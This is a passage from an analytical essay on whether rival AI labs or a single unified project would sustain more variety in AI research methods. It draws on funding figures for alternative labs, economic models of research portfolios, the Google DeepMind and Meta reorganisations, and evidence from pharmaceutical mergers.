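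LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that this will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

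### Two and a half days of spending

AMI, Ineffable and LawZero together have about $2.4 billion, if a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents and LawZero gets the full amount. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year and Meta up to $145 billion. At those maximums, the two companies together would spend $2.4 billion in about two and a half days.

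This comparison is crude. The capital spending figures cover search, advertising and services for cloud customers as well as AI research, but exclude salaries. The outsiders' money has to last several years. The comparison leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent much of their computing power from companies that also serve other customers. The outsiders' total omits Oak Lab, Ndea, university research and donated computing.

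If only a tenth of Alphabet's and Meta's capital spending goes to frontier research, and the outsiders spend their $2.4 billion over three years, the outsiders would have about 2% as much per year as the two companies. If all of the companies' capital spending is counted, the figure would be about 0.2%. The true figure could fall outside this range, but no plausible correction would make the two budgets comparable.

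### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks were once a minority approach too. Interest in them fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple networks in 1969. It revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what backpropagation, now the standard training method, could do. By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, but several funders had continued to support neural network research.

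| Date | Funder | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US Office of Naval Research, System Development Foundation | Backpropagation |
| From 1988 | AT&T | LeCun's networks for reading handwriting, in commercial cheque readers by 1996 |
| 1998 | Gatsby Charitable Foundation | A research unit in London, with Hinton as its first director |
| 2004 | CIFAR, a Canadian research institute | A programme under Hinton that also supported LeCun and Bengio |

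In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. It made errors on 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later Google bought their company.

AlexNet's success depended on several things, only some of which the funders in the table had paid for. Hinton had trained the people, and Krizhevsky had written fast code. Nvidia had developed the chips for video games, though Andrew Ng, who led early work on training networks with them, credits the company with more than luck. In *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), he recalls that its chief executive gave his teams resources long before most people saw the point. ImageNet, with 1.2 million labelled training images, came from a group that hadn't built it specifically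 for neural networks.

The decisive test was also cheap, because AlexNet trained for less than a week on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each when new. A university group could therefore publicly beat everyone else without needing anyone's permission, which is much harder when the leading systems train on tens of thousands of chips.

We also can't infer from one success how often such patience works, because people forget the approaches that stayed neglected for good reasons. In a statement that Zero G Talent reposted, Ndea compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. But deep learning had AlexNet by the end of 2012, and program synthesis has not yet had a comparable success.

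### What makes a reserve usable

If the standard method failed, an unorthodox research programme would help only if people could expand it quickly. The history of AlexNet suggests that this would require trained people, working code, suitable hardware and a way to run a large test.

Ineffable has experienced people, most of whom trained at Google DeepMind. Outside companies therefore depend partly on the frontier labs to train their staff, and the labs can hire those people back, as OpenAI did with some of the founders of Thinking Machines.

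The availability of code varies more. Maes and colleagues have released theirs, as have Case and Danger, so other groups could continue the work if they stopped. Scientist AI doesn't yet have a complete system to copy. A private company that keeps its best code secret is also an unreliable backup, because the code may disappear if the company does.

The hardware requirement is hardest on the programmes that differ most. JEPA models run well on ordinary graphics chips, and AlexNot needs only 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. An agent that updates itself after every experience would be much less suited to chips that process huge batches, so the hardware lottery may affect Oak Lab more directly than AMI.

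Large tests usually require help from a company with an interest in the standard method. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes Ineffable as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer. Ineffable gets its Nvidia chips through Google Cloud, so Google supplies one of Google DeepMind's challengers (Adshead, 2026; Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). LawZero depends less on Nvidia, because it has new infrastructure in Canada as well as computing resources that Nvidia donated.

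Some researchers can avoid much of the cost by starting from an open-weight model. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* argues that many institutions could reach frontier performance by continuing to train such models, with safeguards against degrading their existing capabilities. This helps researchers whose methods add to a pretrained language model, but not Silver, whose approach is to do without one.

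### How ideas return to the large labs

An outside method can also add variety if the big labs adopt it. State-space layers, which keep the running summaries in many recent hybrid models, are an example. Albert Gu and colleagues at Stanford published an influential version in 2021. In December 2023 Gu, by then at Carnegie Mellon, and Tri Dao at Princeton released Mamba, a language model without attention, with code that made it fast on Nvidia's chips.

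Six months later Nvidia compared the designs in 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models were worse than the ordinary transformer at copying information from their input, but a hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 benchmarks. Nvidia now uses state-space layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Capsule networks never became a standard part of large models. Hinton worked on the idea at the University of Toronto around 2011, and in 2017 he and two colleagues at Google published a working version. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents part of an object, including its position and angle. The capsules for a nose and a mouth each predict where the face should be, and the network recognises a face if the predictions agree. The 2017 version did very well on handwritten digits. Two years later,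 the Google engineers Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule operations ran poorly on the available chips and software, which made larger experiments slow and expensive.

Capsules had a famous inventor and a rich company behind them, so neither reputation nor money can explain why the labs took up Mamba instead. Mamba's layers fitted into a standard network, ran fast from the start, and reduced the computation needed for long texts, which was already a problem for the labs. Gu and Dao had proposed doing without attention, but the labs kept only the parts of Mamba they needed, and Nemotron 3 Ultra still has some attention layers. A method that requires replacing the whole system can't be reintroduced layer by layer in this way.

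### Whether the outsiders are large enough

If the frontier labs mostly share one method, these programmes account for much of the remaining variety. Their assumptions also differ from one another. If human text were found to give models dangerous goals, that would undermine ordinary language models but not Ineffable's approach, which depends instead on reinforcement learning working. Program synthesis would survive a failure of reinforcement learning.

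The opposing view is that groups outside the frontier labs are too small to find out whether their methods scale. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The two models have different purposes, but nobody can infer from a model that trains in a few hours how the same design would perform at frontier scale. *RoboJEPA* (2026) takes the right approach by measuring how a JEPA predictor improves with more parameters and more robot data. But it kept the V-JEPA encoder frozen, so the experiment relied on a network that Meta had already paid to train.

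The objection that these programmes are too small seems weaker for the best-funded ones. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. AMI's $1.03 billion would pay for about 185 such runs. Developing a new method involves many more failed experiments than working with a mature one, but AMI and Ineffable can afford to test their methods seriously even if they can't match the labs' largest models.

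In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that aiming the whole field at AGI gives a false impression of agreement, since researchers mean different things by it, and encourages what they call a goal lottery, in which luck or incentives decide what people work on. One of their examples is that deep learning was neglected for decades, partly because of gatekeeping, while industry funded expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules. They recommend many specific goals, many approaches to each, and computing power "more evenly distributed" among them.

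They consider the reply that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, and answer that people want AGI as a goal precisely because it offers a single vision for the field. They accept that some problems, such as climate change, may need a strong consensus. They doubt that benchmarks like Chollet's ARC make research more varied in practice, because people end up competing for the top score.

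The same argument applies to labs outside the frontier group. Kahn reports that the new labs founded in the past two years, including Ineffable, state superintelligence as their mission. These labs bring new approaches to the field but few new goals.

If methods need a minimum amount of computing power to show their value, spreading it evenly could leave every approach without a conclusive test. Suppose there are 100 units of computing power, ten approaches, and a minimum of 25 units for a conclusive test. An even split gives each approach 10 units, which is too few. A funder could instead give each approach 5 units, then use the remaining 50 for full tests of the two most promising. That would work well for methods like Mamba, which looked good at small scale, but it would probably have eliminated neural networks in the 1990s, when they lacked the data and computing power to show what they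 could do.

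## Whether theory predicts more variety from rivals or from one project

Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how single funders and rivals choose research methods, and their models give conflicting predictions about whether a merger would leave more methods in use or fewer. A funder who controls all the computing power can divide it between the method that seems most promising and one less likely to work. Rival labs choose separately, and each wants to be the one that succeeds.

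### Two teams and two methods

Suppose method A works with probability 0.6 and method B works with probability 0.4, independently of A. Two teams compete for a prize worth 1, and each can try only one method. Teams that use the same method succeed or fail together, and if both succeed they split the prize.

If both teams choose method A, which works with probability 0.6, each expects 0.6/2, or 0.30 of the prize. A team that switches to B, which works with probability 0.4, wins the whole prize if B works and A fails (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and half of it if both work (0.4 × 0.6/2 = 0.12). Its expected share is then only 0.28, so both teams stay with A, and the chance that a method works is 0.6. One project in charge of both teams could run both methods, raising that chance to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.76.

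In general, if A works with probability p and B with probability q, switching to B pays when

q(1 − p) + qp/2 > p/2, which simplifies to q > p/(2 − p).

With p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.43, so B falls just short. The benefit of switching goes to the team that stays on A, which gains 0.18 because it no longer has to share every success. The team that moves to B loses 0.02.

A third team changes the outcome. If all three choose A, each expects 0.20. A team that switches to B expects 0.16 + 0.24/3, or 0.24, so one of them will switch. If one of the three then closed down, both remaining teams would choose A, although a single project in charge of all three could have kept a team on B. Variety therefore needn't rise or fall steadily with the number of competitors.

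All this assumes that the single project's leaders know the odds. Suppose they put A's chance of success at 0.95. They would then estimate that running B as well adds only 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, and might cut B to save money. If A's true chance is 0.6, cutting B gives up 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Rivals with other beliefs might have kept B, since a team that puts A at 0.5 and B at 0.4 expects 0.30 from B and only 0.25 from joining its competitor on A.

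### Why rivals may crowd together

Small changes to the contest shift the threshold a lot. The table keeps A's chance at 0.6 and shows how high B's chance must be before a team will switch from A to B.

| Version of the contest | B's chance must exceed |
|---|---|
| Two teams, joint winners split the prize | 0.43 |
| Two teams, joint winners undercut each other until neither profits | 0 |
| Two teams, each joint winner earns as much as a sole winner | 0.60 |
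| Three teams, joint winners split the prize | 0.33 |
| Two teams split the prize, but at most one method can work | 0.30 |

If a joint success would start a price war, a team profits only when its competitor fails, so it has a strong reason to try a different method. But neither team gains by choosing the worse method if both can profit when both succeed.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) makes the classic argument that rivals choose similar projects. In its model, two research units each choose a project from a line. Projects that lie close together tend to succeed or fail together, and projects far from the middle cost more because they are unusual. Society uses only the better of the two results, and whoever produces it collects its full value. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, under some symmetry conditions, the rivals choose projects that are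 too similar. A unit that chooses a project less like its competitor's raises the chance that one succeeds when the other fails, but it ignores the part of that benefit that goes to the competitor. They found the same bias when research either succeeds or fails and both units can profit from a joint success.

The model's standard of comparison is an ideal planner who wants the best result for society. A merged company or a government project would match that planner only if its managers wanted the same thing and judged the odds well. The model also fixes the number of units at two, with one project each, so it can't show what happens when a merged organisation closes a team.

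Crowding can also affect which problems researchers work on. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) compares research on different problems rather than different methods for one problem. In a version of its simplest example, one problem is worth 2 and another is worth 1. A lone researcher solves either with probability 3/8, and two researchers on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If both work on the more valuable problem, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for switching to the other, so both stay. Their combined expected payoff is 1.0, but it would be 1.125 if they split up.

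Hopenhayn and Squintani show that competition sends too many researchers to "hot" problems in a wide class of such models. In one rough calculation, the best allocation was worth up to 20% more than the competitive one. The loss can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each success, because competitors hurry to solve the best problems and ignore the value those problems would have if left for later.

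This could apply to the labs' shared interest in coding agents, for example. But a merger wouldn't necessarily direct the freed researchers to something more useful. In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar find that a merger moves investment away from the more profitable project. This helps consumers if the firms capture a larger share of that project's social value than of the other's, and harms them if the share is smaller.

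### When each firm can run several methods

The contest favors a single project from the start because each rival can run only one method, whereas real labs can run several. In *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, Sah and Stiglitz (1987) removed the one-method limit and found conditions under which the number of firms doesn't affect the amount of research.

Suppose each project costs 8 and succeeds independently with probability 0.2. A firm earns 100 if it is the only one to succeed, and nothing if another firm succeeds too, because they compete on price until the profit is gone. One project is worth 0.2 × 100, or 20. A second adds value only if the first fails, so it is worth 20 × 0.8, or 16. The next three are worth 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2. A sixth would be worth 6.6, which is less than it costs, so the industry runs five. The total is the same whether one firm runs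 all five or five firms run one each, because a project adds to its owner's profit only if all the others fail, whoever owns them.

Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'*, disputes that this result holds in a wide range of situations. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, show that it breaks down when competition is less fierce. They consider firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, so that several successful firms can all make a profit. Additional firms give the industry more reasons to run projects, since each can profit from its own success. But each firm also sells less, so a cheaper production method saves it less money. In their numerical example, the total number of projects is highest with four firms and falls as more are added.

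More projects are not always better for society in these models. A firm that succeeds supplies only part of the market, while its unsuccessful competitors keep producing at the old cost, so average production costs can rise with the number of firms even as the chance of at least one success increases.

Farrell and colleagues also found that competition can produce too much variety. If a patent on one method stops others from using it, a firm that expects to succeed with method A may also pursue B, purely to keep its competitor from patenting it. A firm could similarly hire scarce specialists to keep them from a competitor. The patent version seems to fit AI labs poorly, since they rely largely on secrecy and adopt one another's published designs. The hiring version is more plausible, but the lab would then employ many people whose methods it doesn't really want to develop.

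*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) gives the clearest support to defenders of competition. In its model, firms choose from many approaches that differ only in cost. Exactly one approach will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one. There are no patents and nobody can copy, and any firm that invested in the right approach gets the innovation. Cheap approaches therefore attract several firms, while expensive ones attract one or none. Letina proves that a merger reduces both variety (the share of approaches that at least one firm develops) and duplication, or leaves them unchanged. This result can fail if the merged firm becomes more efficient.

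An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. Suppose there are ten approaches, a sole innovator earns 100, and each of three firms earns 10 from its old product if nobody innovates. Being the only firm on an approach is worth 0.1 × (100 − 10), or 9. After a merger leaves two firms, weaker competition might raise each firm's profit on the old product to 20. The same approach is then worth 0.1 × (100 − 20), or 8, because each firm has more to lose from replacing what it already sells. An approach that costs 8.5 would then lose its only backer, even though the firms are still as able to pursue it as before.

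Letina also finds that fiercer competition between the same number of firms raises variety and lowers duplication. The table above shows the same pattern, since the threshold for B falls from 0.60 to 0 as joint winners earn less. Competition can therefore promote variety through the number of firms or how hard they compete, and many labs could still pursue similar approaches if they compete too gently.

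Richard Gilbert's 2019 paper *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity* models firms that can each run any number of independent projects, and it measures diversity by how many the industry runs. Mergers often reduce diversity, but not always, and they do more harm when the merging firms have large profits that an innovation would threaten. The effect on diversity shrinks rapidly as the number of remaining competitors grows, which suggests that a merger from ten frontier labs to nine might hardly matter, while one that left a single lab could matter a great deal.

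Letina disagrees with Dasgupta and Maskin mainly because they make different comparisons. Dasgupta and Maskin compare rivals with a planner who pursues society's interest, and find that the planner spreads research more widely. Letina compares profit-seeking firms before and after a merger, and finds that they spread research less widely afterwards. A unified AI project could resemble either the planner or the merged firms. A private company with a profitable chatbot would be reluctant to develop a replacement, as Letina's merged firms are. A publicly funded project with nothing to sell wouldn't have that reluctance, though its managers might protect a favoured method to help their careers.

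### Long shots

Variety also depends on whether anyone will back a project that will probably fail. In a winner-takes-all contest, rivals may take too many risks. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its competitor can choose the same range, or a wider one from 3 to 6 with the same average. Their payoffs imply that the wider range raises the competitor's expected earnings by 0.28 but the expected value of the better result by only 0.22. The other 0.06 comes from the first firm, which now loses some contests it would have won. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the competitor would choose it even though society would be better off without it.

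de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, reached a similar result for patent races. When early and late invention times are distributed symmetrically, competing firms can't be safer than society would want, and may be riskier. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, found the opposite in a contest to develop new products. There, competition leads firms to take too little risk, which Cabral traces to a gap between the private and social benefits of research.

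Such a gap can discourage risky projects. Suppose a safe project is worth 10 to society and a risky one has a 20% chance of being worth 60, for an average of 12. A firm that captures all the value prefers the risky project. If customers and imitators take half the value of any very large success, the firm gets 30 if the risky project succeeds and 6 on average, so it chooses the safe one. Dasgupta and Maskin assume the winner receives the full social value, which rules this out. AI labs don't capture nearly that much when their competitors can reproduce a breakthrough, so Cabral's conclusion probably describes them better.

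Leading and trailing labs may also behave differently. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of a long race chooses safe research and the laggard chooses risky research. A lab that is behind will stay behind if it improves in the same way as the leader. This gives some support to Epoch AI's suggestion that labs with less computing power have more reason to try risky ideas. A unified project would have no laggard, so its managers would have to choose to fund risky ideas.

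### Layers of approval

These models treat each firm as a single decision-maker. Farrell and colleagues also studied firms in which several levels of management must each approve a proposal. In their example, a reviewer approves 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. The table compares this arrangement with one in which an idea goes to three independent labs and needs approval from only one.

| Who decides | Good idea gets funding | Bad idea gets funding |
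|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 40% |
| Three levels, all of which must agree | 22% | 6% |
| Three labs, any one of which can agree | 94% | 78% |

In Farrell and colleagues' model, three levels of management stop nearly all bad ideas, but also more than three-quarters of the good ones. The model assumes an unlimited supply of ideas, so a firm that mistakenly rejects a good one can replace it. Farrell and colleagues note that rejections would do more harm if good ideas were scarce. Alternatives to the transformer seem closer to that case, since few of them have experienced people and working code behind them.

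In the same example, when reviews cost nothing, extra levels of approval always raised the chance that research would succeed, because firms wasted less money on bad projects. When each review cost 0.8, against 5 to run a project, extra levels reduced both the number of projects and the chance of success, and firms with more than two levels did no research. In another of their models, where firms fix prices together and don't license inventions, fewer, larger firms choose at least as many levels as more numerous, smaller ones, because they can spread the cost of management over more research. A large unified project may therefore add levels of approval for sensible reasons and fund fewer unusual ideas as a result.

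The three labs' advantage depends on their reviewers judging ideas independently. If the reviewers all trained in the same places and always agree, three labs will approve the same ideas as one.

### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Copying is fast in AI, as the spread of reasoning models and sparse attention showed. Most of the models above exclude copying, but adding it to the contest changes the result. Suppose a team that fails can copy a successful competitor and take a share c of the prize. With both teams on A, each still expects 0.30. A team that switches to B now expects 0.28 + 0.20c, so it will switch if c is more than 0.1. If c is 0.5, each team gets half the prize whoever makes the discovery, so both prefer the combination of approaches most likely to produce one.

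Gerlach, Roende and Stahl, in *Market and Technical Risk in R&D*, likewise find that spillovers, in which one firm benefits from another's research, lead to more varied research. A lab that can quickly copy the standard method loses less by trying something else.

But copying also weakens the incentive to do any research. If copying earns half the prize, a team that does no research and waits for A to work expects 0.30. Running B raises this to 0.38, so it is worthwhile only if B costs less than 0.08. A single project that owned the whole prize would gain 0.16 by adding B, so if B costs 0.10, the single project runs it and the rivals don't. This second effect also appears in Gilbert's 2019 model, where a merger can increase research when spillovers are large.

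The cost of each attempt therefore decides which effect of copying is stronger. Labs can test many ideas cheaply on small models, so the protection that copying gives should encourage variety there. A full-size training run with an untried design is far more expensive, and competitors may copy what the lab learns without sharing the expense. High costs also make duplication more wasteful. If four labs each pay for a similar run, a unified project with the same total budget could use the standard method once and test two others. But it would have that budget only if its funders kept spending as much as the competing labs had. Dasgupta and Maskin found that rivals spend more than is efficient to win, so a government that had ended the race might well cut the total.

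The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that investors expect more than one lab to do well. This puts the labs closer to the rows of the table in which joint winners share a prize or each earn a full one than to the price war that pushes rivals toward different approaches, which weakens the case that competition creates variety. But valuations aren't profits, and a price war between equally good models could still happen.

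Income after failure also complicates forecasts about mergers. *Mergers and R&D Investment* (Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2026) reports that most earlier models in which research raises the chance of success assumed that a firm that fails earns nothing. If a failed firm can keep selling its existing product, a merger may raise or lower investment, depending on how much research the firms did before. In some markets a merger raises investment only if success was unlikely beforehand, and in others only if it was likely. The model covers how much firms invest, not how many methods they try, and the two can move in opposite directions. The paper describes earlier work by Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo in which a merged firm innovates more by concentrating its research in one lab.

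When rivals share the same beliefs, theory predicts more variety from a single project. Suppose everyone gives method B a 0.4 chance of success, and each method costs 0.05 of the prize to run. Two rivals who can't copy each other will both choose A if they put its chance of success above 0.57. A single project that values success at the full prize will keep B until its leaders put A's chance above 0.875, when B adds less than it costs. Between those two figures the single project has more variety, and above 0.875 nobody runs B. Das and Klein (2020) find a weaker advantage for coordination under similar assumptions in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*. In their model, two firms with a common belief choose between a traditional and an innovative method. The firms behave just as a joint owner would want if they are equally able to exploit the innovative method, but not otherwise.

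*The Effect of Mergers on Innovation* (Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2025) applies a model with shared beliefs to language models. Two firms don't know whether a line of research can work. Each can watch the other try, so both are tempted to slow down and let the other pay to find out. A merged firm has nobody to wait for, so it may reach the first breakthrough sooner, and it may also persist longer. Suppose that a follow-up product would halve the profit on the first and earn 30% of that profit itself. With a discount rate of 10% and fairly cheap research, the paper's formulas imply that the merged firm continues until the estimated chance that the idea can work falls to 10%, while the rivals' research dwindles to nothing as that chance approaches 16%.

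Das and colleagues conclude that mergers are more desirable when it is very uncertain whether an idea will work, and less desirable once the path is clear, when a merged firm may block the follow-up product to protect the original. By that reasoning, a merger would help a search for new methods more than it would help a race to scale up transformers.

Their example from AI points the other way. Google had capable language models before 2022 but did not offer them to consumers, which Das and colleagues attribute to pessimism. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Google followed within months. If OpenAI had shared Google's doubts, it would have held back as well. A merged company under Google's management might have waited even longer, since nobody outside it would have shown that the product could succeed.

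Differences in belief are therefore the strongest reason in these models to expect more variety from rivals. Two labs that both put A at 0.95 will both choose it, so their rivalry adds no variety. If one of them instead puts A at 0.5, it will choose B without needing the other's permission. A unified project could reproduce this only by giving people who doubt its main method a budget that its leaders can't take back.

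## What mergers and plans for joint projects show

Google ran two rival AI labs for nine years, so it has already tried part of what a unified project would need. It had a research team called Google Brain when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and it kept both. DeepMind became famous for reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, while Google's own researchers invented the transformer. By early 2023 the company was preparing two chatbots. Fortune (2023) reported the test launch of Bard, which ran on Google's LaMDA model, and The Decoder's *Google's top management takes position on AI progress* reported that DeepMind's Sparrow was about to enter beta testing.

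### Google merges its two labs

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. The Next Web noted the rivalry between the two teams, and Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who took charge, told staff in a published note that they needed to simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

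The clearest documented change is that one family of large models replaced two. Google said the first big joint project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. These became Gemini, and Google later gave Bard the same name. Neither Hassabis nor Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentioned Sparrow when they announced the merger. DeepMind might have dropped Sparrow even without the merger, since Google had little use for two chatbots.

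Research further from the main product survived the merger. *Gemini Diffusion was the sleeper hit of Google I/O* (Goldman, 2025) describes an experimental diffusion language model from the merged lab that produced 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second. The lab also continued its scientific research, including AlphaGenome. Google left the rest of Google Research out of the merger, and that division later produced Nested Learning, its work on continual learning.

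The merger probably wasn't the main reason publishing became harder. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes a Washington Post report that in February 2023, two months before the merger, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff to hold back their work. In 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that vetting of papers had become stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other companies were also publishing relatively less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding had fallen by 14% since 2020.

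Google promised its computing resources to the merged lab, but the announcements included no figures for what either team had before the merger or how the new lab would divide its resources. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the surviving programmes gained or lost effort relative to Gemini.

Google reorganized the lab again in August 2026. According to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chair, his successor Koray Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, and Dean left to start an independent company with Google as a founding investor. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was also moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of the lab and closer to its lobbyists.

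People disagree about whether Google DeepMind has lost its independence. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, cites three anonymous engineers who thought it was losing some. A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. One engineer also said that Google had neglected coding in 2025 because it was preoccupied with search traffic and with beating OpenAI at chat. If so, the whole merged lab followed one set of priorities, and outside competitors exposed the mistake. But a separate Brain or DeepMind might have made the same choice. The merger is also only one possible cause of the lab's troubles. Employees in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) blamed poor morale for delayed models, and competitors were offering Google's researchers a great deal of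 money at the time.

### Meta builds a superintelligence group

In June 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many users, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. In August Wang divided them into four groups. TBD Lab would train the largest models, and FAIR, the long-standing research lab behind V-JEPA 2, would supply ideas for them. The other two groups handled products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from those two groups and FAIR, but none from TBD Lab. Wang explained, much as Hassabis had in 2023, that a smaller team needs fewer conversations to reach a decision.

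FAIR therefore kept its name and some of its researchers, but it had no protection when Meta chose what to cut. Its unusual work didn't stop immediately. The research on sparse memory fine-tuning came out the same month, though it must have begun earlier.

LeCun, who left soon afterwards to start AMI, later told the Financial Times that the new recruits were entirely committed to language models. That is the opinion of someone with a competing method and a company to promote. Meta reorganized and ran its hiring campaign at the same time, so we can't separate the effects of the new structure from those of the new people.

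### Drug companies leave better records

Public registries record a drug's clinical trials even when its owner changes, so researchers can see what happens to individual projects after a merger. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tracked drug projects across the industry, and *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation* (Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers, 2025) tracked only diabetes projects. *Do pharmaceutical acquisitions undermine innovation by disrupting human capital* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) followed inventors instead, and *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared whole companies.

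| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | More than 16,000 drug projects | Acquired projects whose buyer had no overlapping drug | Overlapping projects 23.4% less likely to continue |
| Ornaghi and Cassi | Inventors in more than 500 acquisitions, 1988–2015 | Comparable inventors at firms that nobody bought | 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting; about 11% fewer patents from those who stayed |
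| Haucap and colleagues | Mergers of drug companies in Europe | Similar companies that didn't merge | Substantial falls in patenting and research spending |
| Malek and colleagues | 1,345 diabetes drug projects, 1997–2017 | Similar projects that kept their owner | More terminations under some buyers, fewer under others |

Cunningham and colleagues counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of illness by the same mechanism. The 23.4% is relative, so if half of the other acquired projects showed some development activity in a given year, about 38% of the overlapping ones would. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the purchase, and the gap also appeared among companies with only one drug, so it doesn't just reflect buyers choosing the best of several projects. The researchers estimate that in 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions,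 the buyer acquired the project to end it.

The effect was concentrated in markets with little competition, which suggests a risk for a project that would have no domestic competitor. But the drugs at risk worked by the same mechanism as the buyer's own, so part of what was lost was duplication rather than variety. The buyers also had profits to protect, a motive that a publicly funded AI project would lack.

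Ornaghi and Cassi found a harm that can occur without such a motive. Inventors who moved to another company after an acquisition produced about 30% fewer patents over the next three years. Those who stayed and worked with their new colleagues had only a small, temporary decline, though they had been more productive before the acquisition. Even a public project would have to combine teams and move people, and a researcher who quit would have no other frontier lab in the country to join.

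Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers* quotes Haucap and Stiebale's estimate that competitors' patenting and research spending also fell after mergers, by more than 20% within four years. Even when a study matches similar companies, firms may merge when they expect their field to decline, which would make a merger look more harmful than it was.

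Some acquisitions help drug development. Malek and colleagues found fewer terminations when the buyer already sold diabetes drugs and its own projects resembled the new one in both mechanism and patented technology. Buyers new to diabetes research ended more projects. Al-Chanati (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, summarises evidence that a small firm's drug is more likely to reach the market if a large firm buys it than if another small firm does. An AI start-up with a good method and too few chips might benefit in the same way. But Malek and colleagues left out mergers between big drug companies, and their favourable cases involved buyers that weren't market leaders, so their results provide little evidence about a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic.

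Two 2009 mergers between very large drug companies offer a closer comparison. Comanor and Scherer (2012), in *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, report that by 2011 Pfizer had cut research spending to nearly 20% below its and Wyeth's combined spending in 2008. Merck kept spending roughly constant after it bought Schering-Plough, so the research budget after a merger seems to depend heavily on who is in charge. Comanor and Scherer believe that managers often end "duplicative" projects after a merger and so lose useful parallel attempts, but they call their conclusions suggestive rather than definitive.

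### What the plans would protect

A single project can pursue competing methods if its leaders fear failure more than waste. Comanor and Scherer point out that the Manhattan Project supported five ways of separating the material for an atomic bomb and two quite different bomb designs. Plans for a unified AI project could also require it to pursue competing methods.

*Should there be just one western AGI project* tentatively judges that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It mentions reduced innovation in only one line, in a list of things that might slow the United States down, though an appendix adds that competition might increase innovation enough to justify the extra cost. Forethought's later plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A third approach is a "CERN for AI",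 named after the European physics laboratory. In 2023 the German non-profit LAION published a petition for one, a public facility with at least 100,000 AI chips.

| Plan | Competing internal teams | Protected budgets | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's 2024 note | Expects some racing between teams, but doesn't require rival methods | None | Suggests letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models |
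| Forethought's international design | Allows more than one contractor | None in the draft treaty | Can train freely below a limit, but need approval above it |
| LAION's petition | Leaves this open | None | Would be among the main users |

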